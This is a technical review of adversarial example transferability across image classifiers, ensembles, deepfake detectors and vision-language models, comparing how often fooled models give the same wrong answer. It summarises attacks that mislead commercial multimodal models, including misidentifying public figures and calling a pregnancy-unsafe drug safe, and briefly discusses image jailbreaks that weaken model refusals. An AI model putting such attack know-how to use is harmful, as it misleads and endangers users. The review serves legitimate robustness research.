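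On most models built to resist attacks, the gap between targeted and non-targeted transfer is as wide as it was in 2016. Against a network trained on adversarial examples, L2T's targeted examples produced the chosen class on 0.2% of images, while its non-targeted examples caused an error on 48.6%. Even the weakest non-targeted attacks caused errors on about 40% of images on this network, so it would probably make most of those errors without an attack. OPS is an exception, producing the chosen class on 36% to 70% of images across five defended models, more than on any of the seven ordinary networks. Wang and colleagues don't explain this result, which conflicts with their statement that all the targeted attacks had limited effect on defences.

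## Can training make models more or less likely to make the same mistake?

Training changes which features a model uses, so training experiments can test the feature explanation more directly than comparisons of finished models can. If fooled models make the same mistake because they share features, they should do so more often the more similar their features are trained to be. Training has large effects on transfer. An attacker's chosen class transfers much more often from a slightly robust model, and one method of training models to differ cut transfer between them to 3–6%. But few of these experiments recorded which wrong class each model gave, so training's effect on whether models make the same mistake is less certain than its effect on the fooled ratio.

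### Why robust models might use the same features

Researchers usually make a model robust by adversarial training, which trains it on the most damaging perturbation they can find for each image:

minimise, over the model's parameters, the average of max L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ε sets how robust the model becomes, and a larger ε usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. A pattern that a perturbation of size ε can reverse is of little use under this objective, so the model has to rely on patterns that are harder to reverse.

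Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) argue in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that robust models should share more features than ordinary ones. The texture of a dog's nose, for example, is a small part of a sturdier pattern, the shape of the whole dog. Many such parts predict "dog" about equally well, so different ordinary networks may learn different ones. Robust networks need the sturdier pattern, so they have fewer alternatives to learn from.

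A test of this on CIFAR-10 used the method of Ilyas and colleagues, which gives one photograph the internal activations and the label of another. Each image was then connected to its label only by the features of the network used to make it. A separately trained ordinary ResNet-50 classified 58.3% of these images correctly when they came from another ordinary network, and 79.9% when they came from a slightly robust one (ε = 1/16 in Euclidean size, or about 0.3 of a colour step per value). With a more robust network (ε = 1), accuracy fell to 56.3%.

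So the ordinary network apparently shared more features with a slightly robust network than with another ordinary one. But images made with less robust networks also look more like the first photograph, whose visible content suggests the wrong label. This may have lowered the 58.3%.

### Slightly robust source models

If slightly robust networks use widely shared features, attacks on them should transfer well. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) tested this on ImageNet with ResNet-50 source models that differed only in the ε used in training. Each of 1,000 images had a randomly chosen wrong class as its target. The attack used the logit loss from the previous section and could change each colour value by up to 16 steps. The table shows how often other, ordinarily trained networks output the target class.

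| Target | Ordinary source | Source with ε = 0.1 | Source with ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight convolutional networks (average) | 43.2% | 72.6% | 57.4% |
| ResNet-50 V2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP, trained to match images with captions | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Training the source with an ε of 0.1 raised the success rate on every network tested, even though this ε is tiny on ImageNet, at less than a tenth of a colour step per value. When the attack also worked on the source, each success means that both networks made the same mistake. The experiment changed only the source's training, so a difference in architecture can't explain the result.

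The table shows that same mistakes became more common, but not whether they made up a larger share of all errors. The CIFAR-10 experiments in the earlier paper suggest that they did. With the same limit on the perturbation, slight robustness raised non-targeted transfer only a little and targeted transfer much more. The comparison is indirect because the two kinds of attack use different examples.

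Springer and colleagues also tested whether the attacks transferred a network's internal features or only its final answer. They altered 990 images to make the source's activations match those for each of ten other photographs, then compared the activations in the target. When the target was ResNet-50 V2, the average cosine similarity between the altered image's activations and the photograph's was 0.28 with an ordinary source, 0.51 with a source trained at ε = 0.5, and 0.32 with one trained at ε = 5. For EfficientNet-B4, it was 0.09 with an ordinary source and 0.24 with one trained at ε = 0.1. They concluded that ordinary networks may share only a few, very vulnerable features. Two fooled models can evidently give the same wrong class without representing the image similarly.

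Other changes to the source's training can reduce transfer. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) compared sources trained with and without CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. At a limit of 16 steps, 90.6% of non-targeted examples from an ordinary source fooled a VGG-16, but only 28.6% did when the source was trained with a strong version of CutMix. These figures count any error by the VGG-16, whether or not the source made the same one.

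### When more robustness stops helping

The average for convolutional targets fell from 72.6% to 57.4% as ε rose from 0.1 to 1, and kept falling at higher values of ε. The activations show the same decline. At ε = 5, the match was worse than with an ordinary source for six of the eight convolutional networks.

Springer and colleagues suggest that a very robust network ignores many of the fragile features that ordinary networks use, so an attack on it doesn't change those features. Crawford and colleagues found that the smallest perturbations mostly exploit flaws of a single network. Together, these ideas would explain why attacks transfer best from slightly robust networks. Training with a small ε would remove the flaws specific to one network but keep the fragile features that networks share, while training with a large ε would remove those shared features too. An attack on a network trained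 with a large ε may therefore barely change the features that an ordinary target uses to recognize a cat.

If this is right, examples made on very robust source models should transfer better to robust targets, and they do. Targeted examples from ordinary sources failed to transfer to networks trained with ε = 3, but success rose substantially as the source became more robust.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found a similar pattern with non-targeted attacks. They trained 36 ImageNet architectures, both convolutional networks and transformers, to resist changes of up to 2 colour steps. They then attacked four small networks with changes of up to 16 steps and tested the resulting examples on eight larger ones, using an ordinary and a robust version of each network. The accuracies below are averages over the larger networks, and the last column gives the fall as a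 share of the original accuracy.

| Source and target | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary to ordinary | 78.3% | 32.9% | 58% |
| Robust to ordinary | 78.3% | 26.6% | 66% |
| Ordinary to robust | 64.3% | 48.1% | 25% |
| Robust to robust | 64.3% | 13.2% | 80% |

Robust source models have only a small advantage over ordinary ones against ordinary targets, and ordinary sources do better when the source and target have similar designs. Attacks made on an ordinary DenseNet-121 reduced an ordinary DenseNet-201's accuracy to 8.5%, while attacks made on a robust DenseNet-121 reduced it to 12.0%. Ordinary sources also did better between a small and a large EfficientNet and between a small and a large vision transformer. Ordinary networks of similar design probably share many fragile features, so an attacker gains nothing by avoiding them.

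The degree of robustness can reconcile most of the results. These robust sources were trained against changes of up to 2 steps in every value, which amounts to a Euclidean size of about 3, well past the best setting in the Springer experiments. But a network can resist those changes without resisting every perturbation of Euclidean size 3, and these networks often failed to resist even the changes they had trained for. Under a 20-iteration attack of that size, the four sources classified only 26% to 35% of images correctly. The results aren't fully comparable, though, because the two groups used different attacks and one counted any error, not just a chosen class.

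### Robust models under smaller attacks

A limit of 16 steps is eight times what Awad and colleagues trained their networks to resist, so their result doesn't show that robust models fail within their intended limits. Transfer is much rarer at 4 steps. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* attacked four robust classifiers, two convolutional and two transformers, using PGD without any added method for improving transfer. On average, examples made on one robust classifier fooled another on 5.8% of images. Examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three other ordinary classifiers on 2.8% of images, even though ordinary classifiers are much easier to fool.

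Because robust classifiers resist direct attacks too, the study also divides each transfer rate by the success rate of a direct attack on the target. Robust ViT-B, for example, misclassified 42.0% of images under a direct attack and 13.6% under an attack made on robust Swin-B, a ratio of 32%. Across all pairs of robust classifiers, the ratio ranges from 10% to 32%. Some of this transfer may come from images so close to every robust model's decision boundary that almost any disturbance would push them across.

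Sensitivity maps provide separate evidence that robust classifiers share features. For every colour value in an image, the map records whether increasing it would raise the loss, lower the loss or have almost no effect. Robust classifiers had similar maps even when their architectures differed, but the maps of a robust and an ordinary classifier had almost nothing in common. The robust classifiers were sensitive mainly around the objects in the image.

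At this perturbation size, transfer between an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50 was weak, at 0.4% from ordinary to robust and 5.6% from robust to ordinary. So a robust source's advantage also depends on a large enough perturbation. With only 4 steps, PGD fooled the robust ResNet-50 itself on just 32.2% of images.

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) also used a limit of 4 steps and similarly found that attacks transfer better when the source model matches the target. One strong transfer attack succeeded 87.39% of the time against an ordinary model but only 2.17% of the time against a robust one from 2020. Using robust source models raised success against robust targets by an average of 6.49 percentage points. Neither this study nor the main tests in *Shared Vulnerabilities* recorded whether the models gave the same wrong class.

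### Shared features without shared answers

Robust networks don't necessarily agree more in general. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) compared equally robust networks with each other and found that the more robust they were, the less often they gave the same answer on unaltered images. On images altered to contain only the features that one of the networks used, more robust networks agreed more often.

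The fall on unaltered images doesn't show that robust models' mistakes match less often, because overall agreement includes correct answers:

overall agreement = P(both right) + P(both wrong) × agreement share

Two robust models can agree on fewer images overall than two ordinary models, even when their mistakes match more often. Suppose two ordinary models are both right on 70% of images and both wrong on 20%, and they give the same wrong label on 40% of the images they both get wrong. They agree on 78% of all images. If two robust models are both right on 50% and both wrong on 35%, and they give the same wrong label on 60% of those, they agree on 71%.

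The study also traced the differences to the final layer, which turns a network's features into class scores. On ImageNet, the features became more similar as robustness increased, and retraining only the final layer made the predictions more alike. This fits the proposal by Waseda and colleagues that models can share features but weight them differently. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of ImageNet, however, features on unaltered images didn't clearly converge. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) used a different measure and did find convergence on CIFAR-10, where networks of different architectures tended to ignore the same changes to an image after adversarial training.

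### Training models to differ

An ensemble combines the answers of several models, so its designer wants them to fail on different inputs, or at least in different ways. Using different architectures helps. Hwang and colleagues found that changing the architecture made networks differ more, as measured by attack transfer, than changing the starting weights or training settings. Other methods train the models together and penalise similarity between them.

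Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, proposed adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), which pushes apart the probabilities that the members give to wrong classes. For each training image, it removes the true class from every member's output and scales what remains to length 1. The diversity is the squared volume that these vectors span. With two members whose vectors have a cosine of c, this is

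diversity = 1 − c²

The diversity measure is 0 if two members of the ensemble spread the probability they don't give to the true class over the wrong classes in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no wrong class in common. A further term stops the members from putting all their probability on the true class, which would leave none to spread over the wrong classes. With three members and ten classes, the ideal solution gives each member three wrong classes of its own. For a picture of a dog, one member might give its remaining probability to "car", "frog" and "ship", and another to "plane", "truck" and "cat".

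ADP changes the runner-up classes directly, so it is a natural way to test whether models make the same mistake because they share a runner-up class. In the original experiments, an ensemble of three small ResNets trained with ADP on CIFAR-10 kept 30.4% accuracy under ten-step PGD with a limit of about 5 colour steps, compared with 6.6% for an ordinary ensemble. The gain was smaller with 100 classes. Examples made on one member also caused fewer errors in the others, and targeted examples produced the chosen class less often. The targeted result is evidence about whether models make the same mistake, but the attacks ran for only a few steps.

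ADP ensembles did much worse against a stronger attack. In *DVERGE* (2020), Yang, Zhang and colleagues retrained ADP ensembles and attacked the members with 50 steps of PGD from five random starting points. With changes limited to about 8 colour steps, 60% to 70% of the examples that fooled one member also fooled another. *DVERGE* also cites a 2020 re-evaluation by Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and others as evidence that earlier diversity-trained ensembles remained highly vulnerable.

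The 60–70% figure counts any error, so it doesn't show whether ADP prevented the members from making the same mistake. If the members still favoured different wrong classes under attack, they would make different mistakes whenever they were fooled together. But ADP controls the probabilities only on unaltered training images, so an attack could still move an image to a region where the members favour the same wrong class. Saving each member's predicted labels in this test would show which happened.

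Another approach is to make the members' gradients point in different directions. Yang and colleagues tested one such method, by Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), and found that more than 80% of examples still transferred between two of the three members. Ordinary ImageNet networks also fool one another despite having nearly perpendicular gradients, which makes this result less surprising. *TRS* penalises each pair of members both for similar gradients and for a sharply curving loss, so that gradients that differ at the image should also differ near it.

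### Separating the fragile features

DVERGE, proposed by Yang and colleagues, changes which non-robust features an ensemble's members use. It alters training images with the same activation-matching method so that, for example, member A tends to classify a picture of a ship as a dog. It then trains member B to classify the altered picture as a ship, so B learns not to rely on A's non-robust dog features. The members take turns in both roles.

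B can still use its own fragile features, whereas adversarial training would discourage it from using any. DVERGE's accuracy on unaltered images therefore stays close to that of an ordinary ensemble. Only 3–6% of adversarial examples transferred between DVERGE members, compared with 60–70% between ADP members in the same test.

The members had the same architecture and the same original training images, so this is strong evidence that neither makes transfer unavoidable. It also suggests that the data contain enough different fragile features for three networks to rely on separate ones. As evidence for the feature account, though, it is somewhat circular, because DVERGE trains each member on examples very similar to targeted attacks on the others, which rewards resistance to such examples however the network achieves it.

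Yang and colleagues measured the fooled ratio, which counts any misclassification as a success. With so little transfer, members can't make the same mistake often, but when an attack does fool more than one of them, their wrong answers could still match more or less often than before. Members that still share some feature would probably give the same wrong answer on images where an attack exploits it.

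### Voting and disagreement

For an ensemble that votes, the agreement share can matter as much as the fooled ratio. Suppose an attacker with access to model A makes 1,000 adversarial pictures of cats that fool it, and models A, B and C vote on each picture. In the first row of the table, each picture has a 40% chance of fooling B and, independently, a 40% chance of fooling C. A fooled model repeats A's wrong answer 75% of the time. The example also assumes that when B and C are both fooled and neither repeats A's answer, they give different answers from each other.

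| Fooled ratio | Agreement share with A | Majority right | Majority wrong | All three give the same wrong answer | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 75% | 360 | 510 | 90 | 130 |
| 40% | 25% | 360 | 190 | 10 | 450 |
| 4% | 75% | 922 | 59 | 1 | 19 |

The fifth column is a subset of the fourth. The first two rows have the same fooled ratio, but the majority is wrong on 510 pictures in one and 190 in the other. If A and B both answer "dog" and C answers "cat", "dog" wins. If B answers "frog" instead, there is no majority, and the system can refuse to answer or ask a person. Reducing the fooled ratio to 4%, roughly DVERGE's level, helps much more than reducing the agreement share, because B and C then usually outvote A.

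A system could also accept only unanimous answers. It would then accept 90, 10 and 1 wrong answers in the three cases, but it would reject all the other pictures, including those the majority classified correctly. It would also reject some unaltered images. The three ADP networks on CIFAR-10 each misclassified between 9.3% and 9.9% of unaltered test images, so they could disagree on up to 28.6% of them.

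Both ADP and DVERGE average the members' probabilities instead of counting votes, so one fooled member can decide the result. Suppose an attacked image of a cat fools only A, which gives "dog" 99% and "cat" 1%, while B and C each give "cat" 60% and "dog" 30%. The average is 53% for "dog" and 40% for "cat", though a vote would have chosen "cat". An attack on an averaging ensemble therefore doesn't always have to cause the same mistake in several members.

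Disagreement among an ensemble's models can help detect an adversarial image even when the ensemble's final answer is wrong. Pang and colleagues used ADP's diversity measure to separate 1,000 adversarial images from 1,000 unaltered ones. They report that it worked well on perturbations large enough to fool the ensemble almost every time. The attacks were standard ones, not designed to avoid detection. An attacker who knew about the detection method could try to keep the diversity at its normal level.

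Someone with access to all the members can attack them together, as in the previous section, and steer them towards one wrong class. Diversity training offers limited protection against this because each member still has fragile features. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that DVERGE's robustness to direct attacks is quite low. Combining DVERGE with adversarial training gave higher accuracy on unaltered images and better resistance to transferred attacks than adversarial training alone, but less resistance to large direct attacks. They attribute the lower resistance to the networks' limited capacity, since learning a variety of fragile features leaves less room for robust ones.

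## Does the pattern hold for models without a shared list of classes?

No published study seems to have measured how often two models with free-form answers make the same mistake after a non-targeted attack. Targeted attacks can make most current vision-language models, including closed commercial ones, describe the same wrong content, so these models probably respond to some of the same patterns that a perturbation can insert. But the attacker chooses that content, so these results can't show whether the models would make the same mistake under a non-targeted attack.

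### Deciding whether two wrong answers match

When models share a list of classes, a computer can check whether two labels match. Without a shared list, one model might answer "terrier" and another "a small brown animal on a sofa". Someone then has to decide whether they made the same mistake, and a lenient judge will find more matches than a strict one. The aircraft photographs raised a mild form of this problem, because two models that named different Boeing variants still agreed on the manufacturer.

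Chance agreement is also harder to calculate, because there is no fixed number of wrong answers. One could instead pair one model's wrong answer on an image with the other model's wrong answer on a different image, and have the same judge compare them. With fixed labels, the rate of matches nearly equals the frequency-based baseline, Σ p_c · q_c. With free text, it would show how often the judge matches unrelated answers.

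### Clarifai

Liu and colleagues ran into this problem in 2016, when they tried their ImageNet examples on Clarifai, a commercial image classifier. They didn't know what data it was trained on or what type of model it used. It returned several labels for each image, and its labels differed from ImageNet's. They judged its labels correct for all 100 original images.

Clarifai gave labels unrelated to the true class to 57% of the targeted examples made on VGG-16, but labels close to the chosen class to only 2%. For examples made on four networks together, the figures were 76% and 18%. For a picture of rose hips whose chosen class was "stupa", a Buddhist monument, Clarifai returned "Buddha", "gold" and "temple". If all the close labels were also unrelated to the true class, about 24% of the errors caused by the four-network examples were close to the chosen class, compared with 4% for VGG-16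 alone.

Liu and colleagues made these judgments themselves, and several labels per image gave them several chances to see a resemblance. Most of their non-targeted examples also fooled Clarifai, but Liu and colleagues didn't report whether its wrong labels resembled the source networks' wrong labels.

### Models with no classes in common

In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* (2021), Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues matched classes between models without relying on human opinion. They showed the target model ordinary images from the source model's classes and recorded its answers. For example, a model with no "lizard" class tends to label lizards "snake", so "snake" corresponds to "lizard". They then made adversarial examples designed to make the source model answer "lizard" and counted how often the target model answered "snake".

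For their main test, they formed 30 groups of ImageNet classes and split them into two lists of 15. They trained the source networks on one list and six target networks on the other. The table gives averages over the six targets for the stronger of two attacks. The last column is the third divided by the second, which is roughly equivalent to the agreement share.

| Class aimed at on the source → corresponding class on the target | Any error | Corresponding class | Share of errors |
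|---|---|---|---|
| Small vehicle → large vehicle | 75.8% | 65.3% | 86% |
| Lizard → snake | 69.8% | 56.5% | 81% |
| House cat → big cat | 74.1% | 54.1% | 73% |
| Insect → beetle | 68.0% | 32.0% | 47% |
| Fish → crab | 61.3% | 25.0% | 41% |
| Boat → large vehicle | 59.9% | 2.1% | 4% |

If the targets had spread their errors evenly over 14 wrong classes, each share would be about 7%. Most shares are far higher, so models can make equivalent mistakes even when they have learned different classes from different images. Boats are an exception. The target networks tended to label ordinary boats "large vehicle", but perturbations aimed at "boat" almost never produced that label. A perturbation apparently adds only some of the features that lead the target to label a boat "large vehicle", and perhaps not the ones that matter.

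Before any attack, three target networks with different architectures also assigned the unfamiliar images to much the same classes. Inkawhich and colleagues attribute this mainly to the data and hardly at all to the architecture.

In a harder test, the source models were trained to recognize ImageNet's objects and the target models to recognize 365 kinds of scene. Across 20 pairs of classes, the stronger attack caused errors on 76% to 95% of images and produced the corresponding scene on 7% to 81%. The weaker attack caused errors on more than half the images but never produced the corresponding scene on more than about 10%. As with ordinary classifiers, causing any error was much easier than causing a chosen one. Inkawhich and colleagues note that Muzammal Naseer and others had already achieved non-targeted transfer between models with no classes in common.

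### What vision-language models describe

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text. Most attacks on these models are targeted. The attacker alters a photograph so that publicly available image networks represent it like a second, unrelated photograph, then tests the altered photograph on other models. Researchers usually score the result by having the attacked model describe both the altered photograph and the second one. A language model then rates how similar the two descriptions are from 0 to 1, and a rating of about 0.5 or more counts as success.

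By this measure, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* reports an average success rate of 75.0% on six commercial models. On five newer models, tested in August 2026, the average was 66.7%, with individual rates from 55.7% for GPT-5.6-Luna to 81.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report 77.1% on ten commercial models in *One Attack to Fool Them All*. Both attacks could change each colour value by up to 16 steps. When Nie and colleagues lowered the limit to 8, their average on six of the models fell from 81.4% to 47.7%.

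A lenient judge doesn't explain these rates. The weakest attack in the first study succeeded only 0.1% of the time on the six commercial models, so the judge hardly ever matched a description with an unrelated photograph.

The rates also imply some agreement between models. On the same 1,000 images, the attack in the first study succeeded 82.2% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 78.9% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so it must have succeeded against both on at least 82.2 + 78.9 − 100 = 61.1% of the images. But the judge compared each model's answer with that model's own description of the second photograph, not the two models with each other. If the second photograph showed a dog beside a red car, one model might mention only the dog and the other only the car, and both answers could count as successes.

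People's names are easier to compare. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, altered photographs of ten public figures to make each person pass for each of the other nine, producing 90 images. They asked four commercial models to identify the person in each image. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Model | Didn't name the real person | Named the chosen person | Chosen person as a share of failures |
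|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 86 | 49 | 57% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 79 | 44 | 56% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86 | 32 | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76 | 20 | 26% |

The first column counts every answer that failed to identify the real person, so it may include answers that named nobody. The closest thing here to non-targeted errors is the set of failures where the model didn't name the chosen person, which included 56 images for Gemini and 54 for Llama. If both models had named the same third person on many of these, that would be evidence of a shared mistake the attacker didn't choose, but Zhang and colleagues don't report the names. They report that success varied substantially with whether the real and chosen people shared attributes such as gender and race, which fits the earlier finding that a nearby class transfers more easily than a distant one.

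The gap between fooling a model and controlling its answer can also narrow. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) tested several versions of one attack on three open models. On LLaVA, a basic version fooled the model on 67.7% of images and produced the chosen content on 27.6%, while the full version fooled it on 99.6% and produced the chosen content on 96.4%.

Some of the agreement may come from a shared image encoder, the part that turns pixels into the numbers the language model receives. *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (2026) reused images made to fool classifiers for captions and questions. On average, the chosen object appeared as part of the scene in 30% of captions for ordinary photographs and 41% for infrared ones. Several of the models tested use the same encoder, so if the attack changes its output, they all receive the same misleading numbers. Commercial developers rarely disclose their encoders,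 so outsiders can't tell how much this contributes to transfer between their models.

Models can also give the same answer when they identify an image as different things. Zhang and colleagues started with a photograph of an acne drug that is dangerous in pregnancy and altered it to resemble a prenatal supplement. Five models each answered in all five attempts that it was safe to take. A judge who reads only "safe" can't tell whether all five identified it as the supplement or some identified it as another harmless product.

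### Non-targeted attacks on vision-language models

Researchers have made non-targeted attacks on these models, but they measure the damage and don't compare the wrong answers. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, made examples on one open model and had five other models describe them. They report success rates of 67.7% on Claude 3.5 and 67.5% on GPT-4o, but only 10.5% on BLIP-2, an open model.

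These figures are hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues count an attack as successful when the similarity between image and description falls below the average for unaltered images. About half of unaltered images would normally fall below that average too, so 67% doesn't mean that the attack fooled the model on two-thirds of the images. BLIP-2's rate is lower than the roughly 50% that unaltered images should produce, and the description of the measure doesn't explain why.

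In the same paper, Yu and colleagues computed perturbations on a nearly featureless image, the average of a whole dataset, and then added them to real photographs. The perturbations still worked on the source model and transferred fairly well to a related model, but much less well to models of a different type. Because the average image contained so little, the perturbations must have depended mostly on properties specific to the source model. Removing the part of the attack that pointed in the same direction as these perturbations raised success on one model of a different type from 56.9% to 70.1%, in a test of matching images to captions. This is consistent with the evidence from classifiers that perturbations can contain both shared features and flaws of a single network.

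*DarkLLM* (2026) reports a non-targeted success rate of about 19% on image captioning. *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (2026) reports that captions deviated significantly from the expected ones. Neither paper reports whether different models produced similar wrong captions.

Models' mistakes would be fairly easy to compare on questions with short answers. Nie and colleagues asked six commercial models questions about images and found that their attack cut average accuracy from 60.7% to 16.1%. Many answers to such questions are a single word or number, so a computer could check whether two models gave the same wrong one. Repeating the test with a non-targeted attack would provide the missing count of matching wrong answers. Giving every model the same list of options would also work, because the models would again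 share a set of classes.

### Deepfake detectors

When a detector sorts faces into only "real" and "fake", fooled models always make the same mistake, so the agreement share carries no information. Non-targeted and targeted attacks are also the same in any two-class task. Yes-or-no questions create a similar problem for vision-language models. Zhang and colleagues altered eight photographs of historical events, and six models called them fake between 37.5% and 100% of the time. But two models that both answer "fake" may do so for different reasons.

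Such detectors can still show what makes errors transfer. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 of them, one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five sets of fake images. For each detector, they altered 2,000 fakes so that it would classify them as real, then tested the altered images on all the others. They used two attacks, one a standard combination of methods and the other designed to keep working when the image was slightly rotated, shifted, resized or blurred with noise.

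The table shows the increase in transfer, in percentage points, when the source and target models shared a property and their other measured properties were held fixed.

| Property in common | Standard attack | Attack that survives small changes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Set of fake training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad type only (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

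Mamede and colleagues suggest that detectors of the same design respond similarly to small changes around an image, while detectors with the same training data learn overlapping features. This fits Crawford and colleagues' finding that attacks on features survive small rotations and colour changes. An attack that has to survive such changes should therefore depend more on the features the network learned from its training data. But the two attacks also differ in other ways, and each detector was trained only once.

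Transfer averaged only 7.2% for the standard attack and 19.5% for the other. But when Mamede and colleagues counted an image as fooling a target if any source produced a successful version, the rate was 64.5%, even though they excluded sources that shared the target's design or its full set of fake training images. A detector that resists examples from one source may simply have little in common with that source.

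### Changes to the input and to internal representations

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) propose a general reason why some attacks transfer and others don't. They argue that changes to the input can transfer because models trained on similar data learn similar functions from input to output. Changes made directly to a model's internal representation usually don't transfer, because each model arranges its representation differently.

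They prove this for a simple case. One network computes its output as w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the image, a list of H numbers. A second network has the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The matrices cancel, so both networks give the same output for every image, and any change to the image affects them equally. Now add δ to each network's representation instead:

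change in the first network's output = w · δ

change in the second network's output = w · Qδ

If Q is a random rotation and δ is the change that most damages the first network, then the effect of δ on the second network divided by its effect on the first averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√H, where H is the number of dimensions. With 512 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.04, and δ is as likely to help the second network as to harm it.

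The proof assumes that the two networks compute the same function, so they would make the same mistake on every altered image. It therefore can't show how often real networks agree. It does show that two networks can agree completely while their internal representations look unrelated, which helps explain why Springer and colleagues found transfer between networks whose activations matched poorly.

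Gupta and colleagues also tested the idea on ten ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds. Image perturbations aimed at a chosen class worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks not used to make them. Perturbations of an internal layer worked on the networks used to make them but rarely on others, with some exceptions at the first layer. Changes to internal representations did transfer between language models that were fine-tuned from the same original and had nearly identical representations.

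Gupta and colleagues developed the argument to explain why two 2024 studies had failed to transfer image jailbreaks, which are images that get a vision-language model to comply with requests it should refuse. In many such models, an adapter converts the image into the language model's internal format. They therefore treat an image as a change to the language model's representation. They found that different models' adapters produced dissimilar results.

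The 2026 attacks on image descriptions transfer well between vision-language models, even though the result above, taken alone, would suggest that altered images shouldn't transfer between them at all. Zhang and colleagues note the same contrast and attribute it to perceptual representations that different architectures share. The attacker's goal probably matters more than whether an image counts as input. Developers train all of these models to describe pictures correctly, so the models learn similar functions from pixels to descriptions, and a perturbation that adds features of a dog can mislead many of them. The models aren't trained to respond alike to an image that weakens their refusals, so that effect may depend on the details of each model.
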